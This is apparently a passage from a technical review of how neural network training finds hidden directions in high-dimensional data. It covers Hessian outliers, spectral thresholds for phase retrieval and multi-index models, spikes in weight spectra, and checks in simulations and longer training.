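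A symmetric function of two projections can have one direction of each kind. Take $y=z_1+z_2+z_1z_2$ and let $u=(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v=(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$. Then

$$y=\sqrt2\,u+\tfrac12(u^2-v^2).$$

Here $v$ is hard because reversing its sign changes neither $u$ nor $y$, and $u$ is easy because the label has a linear part in $u$. The difference $v$ is hard for every symmetric function, but $u$ can be hard too, as it is for $y=z_1z_2=(u^2-v^2)/2$.

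The target $x_1+x_1x_2$ has no hard direction, because $x_2$ can be learned from the label once $x_1$ is known. For $x_1+x_2x_3$, the directions $x_2$ and $x_3$ span a hard plane, because each would be easy to learn only if the other were already known.

For most common targets, efficient algorithms can find the hard directions from order $d$ samples, but only when $n/d$ exceeds a threshold, so "hard" here does not mean computationally infeasible. Montanari and Wang write $\delta_{\text{alg}}$ for the lowest threshold that efficient algorithms are believed to achieve, and $\delta_{\text{NN}}$ for the network's threshold. For noiseless phase retrieval, $\delta_{\text{alg}}=1/2$.

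### The weights after a constant number of steps

Because every step reuses the same data, Montanari and Wang describe the weights with dynamical mean-field theory, the method behind the two-step result for narrow networks. It follows one typical random sample instead of all $n$. For a single neuron, let $V(t)$ be the neuron's input on this sample after $t$ steps. Then

$$V(t)=W(t)-\frac1\delta\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}R(t,s)\,F(V(s),y).$$

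The Gaussian variable $W(t)$ is the input the neuron would receive from a fresh sample. $F$ is the step size times the derivative of the sample's loss with respect to the neuron's input, and $R(t,s)$ measures how much of a small change to the weights at step $s$ remains at step $t$. The sum is the sample's effect on its own prediction. After one step on the squared error from a small initial output, the sum is about $(d/n)\,\eta\,\sigma'(V(0))\,y$, which is the same leaked label as in the two-step analysis.

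A second equation of the same kind describes a typical coordinate of the weights. Solving the two equations together, one step at a time, takes an amount of computation that depends on $t$ and $m$ but not on $n$ or $d$. Montanari and Wang estimate the averages from 900,000 random draws per step.

After any fixed number of steps, the alignment of the weights with the hard subspace provably tends to zero, because $V(t)$ depends on the hard projections only through the label. The weights still move, and for $z^2$ they partly fit the training labels without learning anything about the hidden direction.

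### The Hessian and its outlier

The next task is to find the curvature of the loss at the point that training has reached. For one neuron with output $\sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle)$, the Hessian is

$$H(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nG_i\,x_ix_i^\top,\qquad G=\ell''\,\sigma'^2+\ell'\,\sigma'',$$

where $\ell'$ and $\ell''$ are the derivatives of the loss with respect to the neuron's output. This is a sample covariance in which each sample has its own weight $G_i$, and some weights can be negative. The bulk follows a generalised Marchenko–Pastur law. Its Stieltjes transform $\alpha(z)$ solves

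$$z+\frac1{\alpha(z)}=\delta\,\mathbb E\Bigl[\frac{G}{\delta+G\,\alpha(z)}\Bigr],$$

where the distribution of $G$ comes from the mean-field equations. If all weights equal 1, this reduces to the usual Marchenko–Pastur equation with $c=1/\delta$.

The standard proof requires the weights $G_i$ to be independent of the inputs, but here they depend on the inputs through $\theta(t)$ and the labels. Montanari and Wang solve this by conditioning on the training trajectory. The trajectory fixes only a bounded number of linear functions of the Gaussian matrix $X$, and the rest of $X$ behaves like independent noise. The dependence therefore adds only a low-rank term to the Hessian, which can create outliers but cannot change the bulk.

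Let $V_*$ be the typical sample's projection onto a single hard direction, and let $c(t)$ be the lower edge of the bulk. **The Hessian has an outlier aligned with the hard direction at any solution of**

$$z=\mathbb E\Bigl[\frac{\delta\,G\,V_*^2}{\delta+G\,\alpha(z)}\Bigr],\qquad z<\min(c(t),0).$$

The eigenvalue has to be negative as well as outside the bulk, so that the loss curves downwards along its eigenvector. The alignment of the eigenvector with the hidden direction tends to

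$$\Bigl(1+\mathbb E\Bigl[\frac{\delta\,G^2\alpha'(z)\,V_*^2}{(\delta+G\alpha(z))^2}\Bigr]\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

Subtracting the outlier equation from the bulk equation shows where the signal comes from:

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\frac{\delta\,\alpha G}{\delta+\alpha G}\,(1-V_*^2)\Bigr]=1.$$

If the curvature $G$ were independent of $V_*$, the left-hand side would be zero and there would be no outlier. With unlimited data, the outlier equation becomes $z=\mathbb E[GV_*^2]$. If this average is positive, the loss curves upwards along the hidden direction, and more samples do not help the network learn it.

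To find the threshold $\delta_{\text{NN}}(t)$:

1. Choose $\delta$ and solve the mean-field equations up to step $t$.
2. Compute the distribution of $G$ and the lower edge of the bulk.
3. Check whether the outlier equation has a solution. The right-hand side minus $z$ decreases with $z$, so it is enough to check its sign at $z=\min(c(t),0)$.
4. Repeat with other values of $\delta$ until the smallest one with a solution is known.

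With $m$ neurons, the Hessian has $m^2$ blocks of size $d\times d$. For a convex loss and non-negative second-layer weights, Montanari and Wang show that the diagonal blocks determine the smallest eigenvalue up to an error of order $1/m$. In each neuron's diagonal block, $G$ is $\ell'$ times that neuron's $\sigma''$. A wide network's threshold is the lowest of its neurons' thresholds. The exact theory therefore covers a single neuron, or the limit $m\to\infty$ taken after $n,d\to\infty$, but not a network with, say, five neurons.

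The first two derivatives of the activation and the loss must be bounded, which excludes the squared error when labels are unbounded, as with $z^2$. Without this condition, the bulk can lack a lower edge and the lowest eigenvector can align with a single extreme sample, as in the full-batch example with the correlation loss. Montanari and Wang use the Huber loss instead of the squared error. It is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond that.

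### Noiseless phase retrieval

Montanari and Wang test the prediction on $y=z^2$ with a single neuron that starts at a random unit vector. Its activation is either GeLU (a smooth version of ReLU) or a function they call Quad, $9(1-e^{-z^2/9})$, which is close to $z^2$ near zero but levels off. The table shows the predicted threshold for $n/d$ and the value at which the success rate rises in simulations.

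| Activation | $t=0$ | $t=10$ | Limit of large $t$ | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU | 4.35 | 5.85 | 6.05 | about 6 |
| Quad | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 | about 3.6 |

The simulations use $d=1000$, 2000, 3000 and 4000, with 60 independent runs per setting, most of them limited to 1000 steps. A run succeeds if the cosine between the neuron and the hidden direction reaches 0.5, which is an alignment of 0.25. For GeLU, the success rate rises from near zero to near one around $n/d=6$ at all four dimensions.

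The threshold of 6 is 12 times $\delta_{\text{alg}}$, which at $d=4000$ corresponds to 24,000 samples instead of 2,000. Starting the same neuron from the best spectral estimate reduces the samples needed by a factor of about five, so most of the gap comes from the random start.

The thresholds rise with $t$, so the early steps make the Hessian less informative. A calculation at the random initialization alone would underestimate the number of samples needed.

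Wider networks appear to need fewer samples. With five GeLU neurons, the success rate rises at about $n/d=3.5$. When the width grows with the dimension, from 4 neurons at $d=400$ to 12 at $d=1200$, this rise occurs at a slightly larger $n/d$. Montanari and Wang found the theoretical thresholds for wide networks too computationally demanding to calculate, so these simulations do not test the theory.

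### Delayed generalisation

Grokking is a fall in test error that comes long after the training error has fallen. Montanari and Wang observe it in a run with a GeLU neuron at $d=5000$ and $n/d=17.5$. At first, the training loss falls while the test loss stays near its initial value and the neuron remains almost orthogonal to the hidden direction. The neuron then turns towards the hidden direction, and the gap between the two losses disappears. Both losses level off at about 0.6, because a single GeLU neuron cannot represent $z^2$.

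The theory explains the two phases. In the first, the neuron can only fit the training labels. In the second, it moves along the negative direction of the Hessian. Just above the threshold, the outlier is close to the edge of the bulk, so the second phase takes longer:

| $n/d$ | Step at which the neuron finds the direction |
|---|---|
| 5 | never |
| 10 | about 300 |
| 15 | about 100 |
| 17.5 | about 80 |

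At $n/d=50$, learning is fast and there is almost no gap between the training and test losses.

The delay should depend only weakly on the dimension. A random start at $d=5000$ has a cosine of about 0.014, and growing 35-fold to 0.5 in 80 steps requires growth of about 4.5 percent per step. At that rate, doubling $d$ would add about 8 steps. The two phases are therefore hard to separate in a simulation, and a neuron can sometimes align with the direction even below the limiting threshold, because it starts turning before the Hessian reaches its final, less informative state.

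### The proved part and the hypothesis

Montanari and Wang prove the spectral transition after any fixed number of steps. Above $\delta_{\text{NN}}(t)$, the Hessian has a negative outlier whose eigenvector has positive alignment with the hard subspace. Below the threshold, none of the lowest eigenvectors has such alignment. A second theorem covers the limit $t\to\infty$, taken after $n,d\to\infty$, and assumes that the mean-field process converges. The value 6.05 is an estimate extrapolated from a curve fitted to the first 25 steps.

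Montanari and Wang do not prove that training then follows the outlier. Starting from a cosine of order $1/\sqrt d$, the neuron needs about $\log d$ steps to turn, which is more than the mean-field theorem covers. The simulations support the hypothesis well, since the predicted thresholds match for two activations without being fitted to the success rates. Physicists had already used non-rigorous methods to propose a similar mechanism for phase retrieval. Montanari and Wang consider the idea correct but say that those calculations are not exact in general.

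A negative outlier in the Hessian is not enough to show that the network will learn a hard direction. The Hessian can also have outliers that depend only on the training trajectory and the easy directions, and their eigenvectors are orthogonal to the hard subspace. If the target is known, we can tell the two kinds of outlier apart by checking whether the eigenvector aligns with the hard subspace.

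### Why the network's threshold exceeds the optimal one

A spectral method for phase retrieval chooses a function $T$ of the labels and computes the top eigenvector of $\frac1n\sum_iT(y_i)x_ix_i^\top$. The second phase of training does nearly the same, with $-G$ in place of $T$. But the activation, the loss and the first phase of training determine $G$, so it is not chosen to make the hidden direction visible.

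The cost of this follows from the equations for the Hessian. Let $q=-\alpha G/(\delta+\alpha G)$, with $\alpha$ evaluated at the bulk edge. The condition for the edge and the condition for an outlier there are

$$\delta\,\mathbb E[q^2]=1,\qquad \delta\,\mathbb E[q\,(V_*^2-1)]=1.$$

Since $\mathbb E[(V_*^2-1)^2]=2$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $1/\delta^2\le2/\delta$, so $\delta\ge1/2$. Equality requires $q=y-1$, so $G$ is proportional to $1/y-1$. **The optimal choice for phase retrieval is therefore $T(y)=1-1/y$.** It gives a large negative weight to samples with small labels, because their inputs are almost orthogonal to the hidden direction.

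For any other $G$, if the bulk edge is negative and has the usual square-root shape, the threshold is $1/2$ divided by the squared correlation between $q$ and $y-1$. A threshold of 6 corresponds to a squared correlation of only $1/12$.

Part of the loss comes from using the wrong function of the label. Suppose a neuron with a locally quadratic activation starts very close to zero. Its weights barely move in the first phase, and its Hessian has $G$ proportional to $\ell'(y,0)$. For the Huber loss, this gives $T(y)=\min(y,1)$, which gives small labels almost no weight instead of a negative one. The two conditions then give a threshold of about 2.1.

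The rest of the loss comes from randomness. When the neuron starts at length 1, $G$ also depends on its random output, which contains no information about $V_*$ beyond the label. Training adds noise by fitting the labels. A Quad neuron that starts close enough to zero should therefore need about 2.1 samples per dimension instead of 3.6. A simulation could test this.

### Optimal spectral thresholds with several directions

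With several hidden directions, the relevant quantity is the conditional second moment $C(y)=\mathbb E[zz^\top\,|\,y]$. One number per label may no longer be enough, because different directions can require different weights. Krzakala, Mergny and Piccolo (2026), in *Spectral Phase Transitions in Gaussian Multi-Index Models*, therefore study matrices of the form

$$D_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nT(y_i)\otimes x_ix_i^\top,$$

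where $T(y)$ is a small symmetric matrix and $\otimes$ multiplies each of its entries by the matrix $x_ix_i^\top$. They prove that, for any bounded $T$, the spectrum has a bulk and a sharp transition for the largest eigenvalue. When this eigenvalue separates, its eigenvector achieves weak recovery. The lowest possible threshold is

$$\frac1{\delta_{\text{alg}}}=\bigl\lVert\mathbb E\bigl[(C(y)-I)\otimes(C(y)-I)\bigr]\bigr\rVert,$$

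and the choice $T(y)=I-C(y)^{-1}$ achieves it, if necessary after restricting $C(y)$ to the directions with the strongest signal.

For $y=z^2$, we have $C(y)=y$, and the formula gives $\delta_{\text{alg}}=1/2$. For $y=z_1z_2$, it gives about 0.59. Strictly, the optimality theorem requires $C(y)$ to stay above a positive constant, and in both cases this condition fails when the label is close to zero. For a single direction, Mondelli and Montanari had already found the optimal threshold and a function $T$ that achieves it.

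Krzakala and colleagues review the work that led to their August 2026 theorem. Troiani and colleagues derived the threshold by studying approximate message passing, an iterative estimation algorithm, when it starts with a tiny amount of information about the hidden directions. In 2025, two groups showed that spectral methods reach this threshold without that initial information if the matrices $C(y)$ have the same eigenvectors for all labels. Kovačević, Zhang and Mondelli used one weight per sample, while Defilippis and colleagues used matrix weights and conjectured the general result. Krzakala and colleagues prove this conjecture, but for a fixed $T$ they do not rule out that the outlier disappears again at some larger sample ratio.

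The matrix $D_n$ uses only the labels, but the network's Hessian can also use easy directions learned in the first phase. For $y=z_1+z_2+z_1z_2$, knowing $u$ makes the label more informative about $v^2$. The two thresholds are therefore directly comparable only when all directions are hard.

### The Hessian at a random start in overparameterised networks

More neurons can bring the Hessian close to the optimal spectral method even before training. Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2025), in *Overparametrization bends the landscape*, study targets that average the squares of $p^*$ projections. They fit these with a network of $m$ quadratic neurons and the loss

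$$\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2(a+y)},\qquad a>0,$$

where $\hat y$ is the network's output. The denominator limits the influence of large labels. Using field-theory methods that are not fully rigorous, they find that the threshold for an informative outlier at a random start usually falls as $m$ grows. With many neurons, it tends to $p^*(a+1)/2$. As $a\to0$, this approaches $p^*/2$, the lowest ratio at which weak recovery is possible.

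The optimal function explains this result for $p^*=1$. The outputs of many random neurons average to 1, so $\hat y$ no longer adds noise to the Hessian. To leading order, the sample weights that determine the lowest eigenvalues are proportional to $(1-y)/(a+y)$. At $a=0$ this is $1/y-1$, the optimal $G$. The network needs both many neurons and the right loss to reach the optimum.

In this limit, the transition is discontinuous. The eigenvector's alignment jumps from zero to a positive value at the threshold because the density of the bulk decays exponentially at its edge. A finite matrix rarely has eigenvalues in such a thin tail, so its lowest bulk eigenvalue lies at a distance of order $1/\log d$ from the theoretical edge, instead of the usual $d^{-2/3}$. At $d=1000$, these distances are about 0.14 and 0.01, up to constants.

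The lowest eigenvalue can therefore become informative well below the predicted threshold. Annesi and colleagues confirm this in simulations with one neuron. Near the point where the transition changes from continuous to discontinuous, adding neurons can slightly raise the predicted threshold, but it still lowers their estimate for finite matrices. They analyse only the random initialization, and the GeLU results show that training can raise the threshold.

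### Early training as power iteration

A single outlier eigenvector cannot recover several hard directions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, show how a network can find all of them at once. Their neurons start close to zero, come in pairs that cancel the initial output, and have an activation with $\sigma'(0)=0$ and $\sigma''(0)=1$. With suitable weight decay and a moderately large learning rate, each step multiplies a neuron's weights by nearly the same matrix:

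$$w_j\;\longrightarrow\;\text{const}\cdot\hat\Sigma\,w_j,\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell'(0,y_i)\,x_ix_i^\top,$$

where $\ell'(0,y)$ is the derivative of the loss at output zero. This is power iteration, the standard way to compute a top eigenvector by repeated multiplication.

After scaling, let the signal eigenvalues of $\hat\Sigma$ range from $1/\kappa$ to 1, while the noise eigenvalues are of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. A random start has a component of about $1/\sqrt d$ along each signal direction. After $T$ steps, the weakest signal exceeds the noise if

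$$\frac{\kappa^{-T}}{\sqrt d}\gtrsim\Bigl(\frac dn\Bigr)^{T/2},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n\gtrsim\kappa^2d^{1+1/T}.$$

Learning with one step requires order $d^2$ samples, as in the earlier analysis by Damian and colleagues, and taking more steps reduces this number. But each step favours the strongest direction, and after too many steps all neurons point along it. Keeping the weakest direction visible requires $n\gtrsim d\,\kappa^{2T}$, up to logarithms and a factor of $T^2$.

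For example, $x_1^2+\frac12x_2^2$ has $\kappa=2$ under the squared error. At $d=1000$, ignoring constants, logarithms and the factor $T^2$, the two conditions require:

| Steps $T$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n/d$ | 4000 | 126 | 64 | 256 |

It is best to stop training the first layer after about $\sqrt{\log d/\log\kappa}$ steps, a number that grows slowly with $d$. Zhang and colleagues then fit the second layer on fresh data and prove that the test error tends to zero. This requires $d^{1+2\sqrt{\log\kappa/\log d}}$ samples, up to constants and logarithms. The exponent tends to 1 very slowly. For $\kappa=2$ it is 1.63 at $d=1000$, and it falls below 1.1 only when $d$ exceeds about $10^{120}$.

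In the simulations, the smallest sufficient exponent falls towards 1 as $d$ grows. This only weakly supports the theorem, because the simulations used Adam on small batches and because any requirement of the form $n=Cd$ with $C>1$ would also produce a falling exponent.

The theorem also requires that $\hat\Sigma$ contain a signal along every hidden direction. Whether it does depends on the loss. For $H_4(x_1)+H_4(x_2)$, the squared error gives no such signal because the labels have no quadratic part. The Huber loss gives one because it clips large labels, and the clipped labels have a quadratic part. The theorem does not cover targets whose directions become visible only after others have been learned.

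Zhang and colleagues prove that the network learns the whole target, but their constants are not sharp. Montanari and Wang calculate a sharp threshold but do not prove that training succeeds above it.

### Stochastic gradient descent and the outlier eigenvectors

*Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* (Ben Arous, Gheissari, Huang and Jagannath, 2023) proves that in two standard classification tasks with several hidden classes, the path of stochastic gradient descent and the outlier eigenvectors of the Hessian align with the same low-dimensional subspace. When the class means are orthogonal, the path aligns with the eigenvector of the largest outlier, which separates from the other outliers during training.

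The weights align with the outlier eigenvectors even when training ends at a poor classifier, though there are fewer of them than when training succeeds. This alignment therefore does not show that the network has found every class.

*Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* (2025), by the same four authors, calculates the bulk and outliers for mixtures of Gaussian classes. If the classes are separated enough, the Hessian has at least one outlier at every point with fixed summary statistics, such as the overlaps between the weights and the class means. This holds at any ratio of samples to dimensions, so an outlier does not indicate how far training has progressed. Montanari and Wang point out that the calculation uses fresh data for the Hessian. It therefore leaves out the dependence between weights and data that raises the threshold from 4.35 to about 6 in the GeLU example.

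## How to check the predictions in simulations and in longer training

The formulas for spikes and alignments hold in a limit that no simulation reaches, and most of them cover a single gradient step. When a simulation doesn't match them, the network may be too small, the code may use a different convention, or training may have left the regime that the theory covers. A few extra measurements distinguish these cases, which a histogram of singular values rarely does.

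### A test at finite size

The simulation can use a tanh network and a noiseless tanh target with $n=4d$ and $N=2d$. With these sizes the weight matrix is not square, so a mix-up of left and right singular vectors will show.

1. Choose $d=1000$, $n=4000$, $N=2000$ and $\eta=5$, and write down the predictions first. Here $\theta=2.07$, well above the threshold of 1.19. The bulk should end at 2.41, with a spike at 2.78.
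2. Save $W_0$ and compute its singular values. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, warn that the common Glorot initialisation gives the entries variance $2/(d+N)$. With that variance instead of $1/d$, the edge would be at 1.97.
3. Take the step and compute the singular values of $W_1-W_0$. The largest should equal $\theta$, and the others should be a few hundredths at most.
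4. Plot the singular values of $W_1$ with the predicted edge and spike. Below the spike they should match those of $W_0$, which is a stricter comparison than a smooth curve.
5. Compute the squared cosine of the top left singular vector with $\hat\beta$ and with $\beta_*$. The predictions are 0.72 and 0.57, and chance gives 0.001.
6. Repeat with new weights and new data for at least ten seeds, then at $d=500$, 2000 and 4000 with the same ratios. Above the threshold the alignment should settle near 0.57. Below it, the alignment should fall as $1/d$.

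The controls need the same code with different labels. This table gives the limits for the controls and for two common coding mistakes:

| Run | $\theta$ | Top singular value | Alignment with $\beta_*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| as intended | 2.07 | 2.78 | 0.57 |
| shuffled labels | 0.95 | 2.41 | 0 |
| $H_3$ labels, so $c_1^*=0$ | 3.71 | 4.11 | 0 |
| loss without the factor ½ | 4.13 | 4.49 | 0.74 |
| update without the factor $\sqrt N$ | 0.05 | 2.41 | 0 |

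The $H_3$ spike should vary by about 0.25 between seeds, because a few large labels dominate the length of $\hat\beta$. Martin and Mahoney use another control, shuffling the entries of the trained weight matrix. This needs no retraining, and it keeps the distribution of the entries but destroys their arrangement. In this example, the spike should vanish and the edge should return to about 2.42.

Ba and colleagues ran the alignment part of the test at $d=2048$ and $N/d=2$, with tanh for both network and target. Their measurements were close to the theoretical curves over a range of step sizes. This is some evidence that a doubled gradient did not cause the unexpected spike in their histogram at $\eta=2$, because the doubling would also make each measured alignment appear at half the step size the theory predicts, unless the theoretical curves contain it too.

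### How the common failures show

Near the threshold, random variation in the top singular value can hide the gap between spike and bulk. In this example at $d=1000$, a single histogram cannot show whether there is a spike when $\eta$ is between roughly 2.5 and 3.2. The width of this range shrinks as $d^{-1/3}$, so halving it requires eight times the dimension. Martin and Mahoney instead pool 10 to 100 runs, so that a real spike appears as a separate bump. Measuring the alignment usually requires fewer runs to determine whether there is a spike.

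An uninformative spike from the activation appears in the features but not in the weights, and it is already there before the step.

If the step-size convention is wrong, the measured and predicted $\theta$ in the third measurement will differ by the same factor at every $\eta$. A factor of 2 probably comes from the ½ in the loss, and a factor that changes with the width probably comes from a missing $\sqrt N$.

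Reusing the first batch to train the second layer does not change the weight spectrum, so the effect of reuse is visible only in the features and the errors. Shuffling the labels gives a clean test, because the correlation between $\langle x_i,\hat\beta\rangle$ and the label should then be zero on fresh data but about $1/\sqrt{1+n/d}$ on the reused batch.

Outside simulations, the hidden direction is unknown, so Park and colleagues compare the top singular vectors of networks trained from different seeds. If each vector has squared cosine $q^2$ with a shared direction and is otherwise random, two of them have a cosine of about $q^2$. The data must change along with the seed, because networks trained on the same batch all follow the same noisy $\hat\beta$. In the $H_3$ control, such networks would agree to about 0.92, but with new data for each network the agreement would drop to the chance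 level of 0.025. For hidden layers, the comparison must use the singular vectors in input space, since the neurons have no common order across seeds.

### When the bulk stays fixed over many steps

In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues trained both layers of one tanh network in several ways, with $d=1000$, $n=2000$ and $N=1500$. The target was a SoftPlus function of one projection of the input plus a small multiple of the input's squared length. They compared the results with those of the same network linearised around its initialisation.

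| Training | Learning rate | Spectra after training | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| full-batch gradient descent | 5 | bulk unchanged | 0.36 |
| stochastic gradient descent | 0.1 | bulk unchanged | 0.37 |
| linearised network | – | – | 0.32 |
| stochastic gradient descent | 22 | bulk and a spike | 0.24 |
| Adam | 0.092 | heavy tail | 0.21 |

The rates for gradient descent look large because the network uses the neural tangent kernel scaling. Under this scaling, a rate of $\eta$ moves the first layer about as far as a rate of $\eta/d$ does in the convention used here, so a rate of 22 corresponds to about 0.02 per step.

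For full-batch training of the first layer, they prove that the shape of the bulk never changes if the network is wide enough compared with $d$. The learning rate may be of order $n$, which corresponds to a constant step here. Under these conditions, the training error falls to zero, and the weights move a total distance of at most some constant $R$ in Frobenius norm. The squared changes in the singular values sum to at most $R^2$, so no more than $R^2/\epsilon^2$ of them can move by more than $\epsilon$. With $R=2$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, that is at most 16 singular values at any width. These are too few to change the shape of a large bulk, but the theorem does not rule out that they become spikes.

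In experiments that trained each network by stochastic gradient descent until its loss was below $10^{-5}$, whether a spike appeared depended on the learning rate. At low rates the top eigenvalue stayed at the edge of the bulk. Above some rate it separated, and its eigenvector became clearly aligned with the target direction. This resembles the BBP transition after one gradient step, but no formula predicts the critical rate for this longer training. Taking more steps does not simply make up for a smaller rate, because gradient descent follows nearly the same path at all small rates and stops when the errors are gone.

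### Heavy-tailed weight spectra

A heavy-tailed spectrum has no clear edge. Its density falls off slowly, roughly as a power of the eigenvalue. Martin and Mahoney found such spectra in nearly all the large image and language networks that they examined in 2018, and they arranged trained weight matrices in five phases plus a degenerate one:

| Phase | Spectrum | Counterpart in the one-step theory |
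|---|---|---|
| random-like | Marchenko–Pastur bulk | update below the threshold |
| bleeding-out | a few eigenvalues just past the edge | blurred range near the threshold |
| bulk and spikes | bulk with separate outliers | update above the threshold |
| bulk-decay | bulk loses its sharp edge | none |
| heavy-tailed | power law without a usable edge | none |
| rank collapse | many eigenvalues at zero | none |

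The third phase fits LeNet5, a 1998 digit-recognition network that Martin and Mahoney retrained. One of its layers, a 2450 by 500 matrix, had a bulk ending near 3.5 and spikes between 5 and 25. AlexNet, from 2012, was already heavy-tailed. The classification is descriptive, and the boundaries between phases depend partly on fitting. Martin and Mahoney adjust the variance of the bulk to the data, which is a weaker test than predicting the edge in advance. Their method for fitting power laws is reliable only for exponents between about 1.5 and 3.5.

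They also reduced the batch size for a small image network from 500 to 2. As the batch size fell, the network went from random-like to heavy-tailed and its test accuracy rose. They attribute the change to stronger implicit regularisation. But the learning rate stayed the same, so each pass through the data contained 250 times as many updates. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of small-batch noise from the effect of more updates, which can move the weights farther.

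A heavy tail helps prediction when it contains the target's directions, so the alignment needs to be measured separately from the tail here too. Wang, Engel and colleagues started a network from Cauchy-distributed weights, which are heavy-tailed before any training. The tail remained after stochastic gradient descent, but the test error was 1.48, worse than predicting the average label. When the target had five hidden directions, Adam produced a tail whose top 100 eigenvectors aligned strongly with all five. A random 100-dimensional subspace of the 1000-dimensional space would contain only 10 percent of each direction's squared length.

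### A spike that emerges as the noise shrinks

In the linear model of Park and colleagues, each step multiplies the initial noise by $1-\epsilon$ while the signal grows, so a spike can appear in the middle of training. The target has norm 1, and after $t$ steps the signal has reached $1-(1-\epsilon)^t$. A spike exists once

$$1-(1-\epsilon)^t>r^{1/4}\sigma_W(1-\epsilon)^t,\qquad\text{or}\qquad t>\frac{\ln(1+r^{1/4}\sigma_W)}{-\ln(1-\epsilon)},$$

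where $r$ is the ratio of outputs to inputs and $\sigma_W^2$ is the initial variance of the entries times the number of inputs. For a square matrix with $\sigma_W=1$, the signal never exceeds 1, which is exactly the threshold for noise of the original size. The spike therefore appears only because the bulk shrinks.

In simulations of a 100 by 200 matrix, the top eigenvalue after one step left the bulk at the predicted step size of about 0.46. Park and colleagues then added tanh or ReLU to each output and calculated the corresponding boundaries for the first step. These boundaries still separated aligned from unaligned networks fairly well after 75 steps. At very large step sizes, the first step also produced alignment, but this alignment faded with further training, so a spike after one step does not guarantee one later.

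The noise shrinks because the gradient in this model pulls the initial weights towards zero. In a two-layer network with a tiny initial output, the noise would shrink only if weight decay pulled the initial weights towards zero.

### Outlier escape and learning-rate transfer

From the second step on, the updates depend on the initial weights, because the signals that form each gradient pass through those weights. The usual outlier equation assumes that the updates and the initial weights are independent. In *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon track the dependence with dynamical mean-field theory. They calculate the correlations between updates at different steps, and the responses, which measure how a small disturbance at one step changes a later one. The outliers are the points where the determinant of a matrix built from these quantities is zero. With a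 single update and no response, this condition reduces to the earlier equation $D(s)=1/\theta^2$. The BBP transition occurs at the first step for which a solution exists.

They solve the equations for a deep nonlinear network whose width tends to infinity while the input dimension, batch size and number of steps stay fixed, and for a deep linear network in the proportional limit. For the nonlinear case, they simulated a tanh network with three hidden layers, ten inputs and a quadratic single-index target, and the outliers matched the predictions. No solution yet covers nonlinear networks at proportional width, which is the setting of the one-step theorems.

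The linear case explains why a learning rate tuned on a small network can work on a larger one. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the rate is too large for the top eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, and this eigenvalue is an outlier that grows during training. Under the maximal-update scaling, which corresponds to the largest step here, the eigenvalue's growth and the largest stable rate are almost the same at every width. Under the neural tangent kernel scaling, both depend strongly on width.

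Lauditi and colleagues also looked at trained networks that their equations do not cover. In residual networks on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the bulk stayed in place and a few outliers emerged at similar positions for widths from 256 to 2048. In a residual network on ImageNet, the bulk shifted and grew a tail, and the effect was stronger in GPT-style language models.

They attribute the difference to the number of outputs. Each output contributes its own direction to the gradient, and the language models had about 50,000 outputs at widths such as 768. The update then has full rank, so the bulk has to change. They confirm this in a linear network with many outputs, but only for one step. The explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differ in data and architecture, so the number of outputs has not yet been isolated as the cause.

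### Spikes made by the noise of single samples

*Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Demir and Doğan, 2026) studies stochastic gradient descent that trains both layers, using one fresh sample per step. The number of steps is proportional to $d$, and each neuron moves a total distance of order 1. The paper splits each weight vector into a part along the hidden directions and a perpendicular part, the complement. Because the inputs are isotropic, one might expect the complement to remain a featureless bulk.

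Instead it develops spikes. Each step adds to the complement the rank-one matrix

$$-\frac{\eta}{N}\,v\,g^\top,$$

where $g$ is the perpendicular part of the input and entry $i$ of $v$ is the prediction error times $a_i\sigma'(\langle x,w_i\rangle)$. The vectors $g$ point in random directions, but the neurons respond to each of them in a similar pattern, set largely by the second layer. Over many steps these random inputs add up to one long vector that all neurons share.

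Demir and Doğan measured the result in a ReLU network with a tanh target, $d=N=1000$, $\eta=0.8$ and 2000 steps. The top eigenvalue of the complement's Gram matrix was $63.3\pm1.6$ over five seeds, while the initial bulk ended at 4. Halving the dimensions roughly halved the top eigenvalue (ratio $0.52\pm0.02$), so the eigenvalue is not a finite-size effect. It was small compared with the whole complement, but 40 percent as large as the part of the weights along the target.

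They call these spikes teacher-induced because the labels enter the calculation, but the spikes' direction contains no information about the target. This direction is probably the online counterpart of the noise in $\hat\beta$. For two samples per dimension, the one-step formula gives a noise-to-signal ratio of $0.197/0.367\approx0.54$, close to the measured 0.40. By the same reasoning, labels unrelated to the inputs should also produce such a spike. In the full weight matrix, the signal and this noise would form a single outlier with an alignment of about $1/1.4\approx0.71$.

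The proofs cover smooth activations with bounded values and derivatives, which excludes ReLU. They establish how the structure builds up, but the value 63.3 was measured. Demir and Doğan also prove that replacing the complement's updates with Gaussian noise of the same mean and covariance leaves the test error unchanged in the limit. In an approximate model of the predictor, the spikes add a non-negative variance term to this error.

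To see whether this matters, they froze the directions of the complement in a ReLU network with $d=N=300$. The test error fell below that of ordinary training, and the part along the target grew at a similar rate. But freezing also stopped the complement from growing in length, as they point out, so the spikes may account for only part of the improvement. This method also requires knowing the hidden directions.

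### Which predictions carry over

A fixed bulk with a few spikes still describes the spectrum after many steps if the network has few outputs and the weights do not move too far. This has been proved in a restricted setting, and results from image networks support it. The description fails under Adam in the experiments above, and in networks with many outputs.

The exact thresholds carry over less well. They assume Gaussian initial weights and an update independent of those weights, which holds for one step and approximately for a few small steps. Real inputs also produce spikes. In a small convolutional network on two CIFAR classes, Wang, Engel and colleagues found outliers in the spectrum of the neural tangent kernel before training, so we can only tell what training added by comparing the later spectrum with the initial one.

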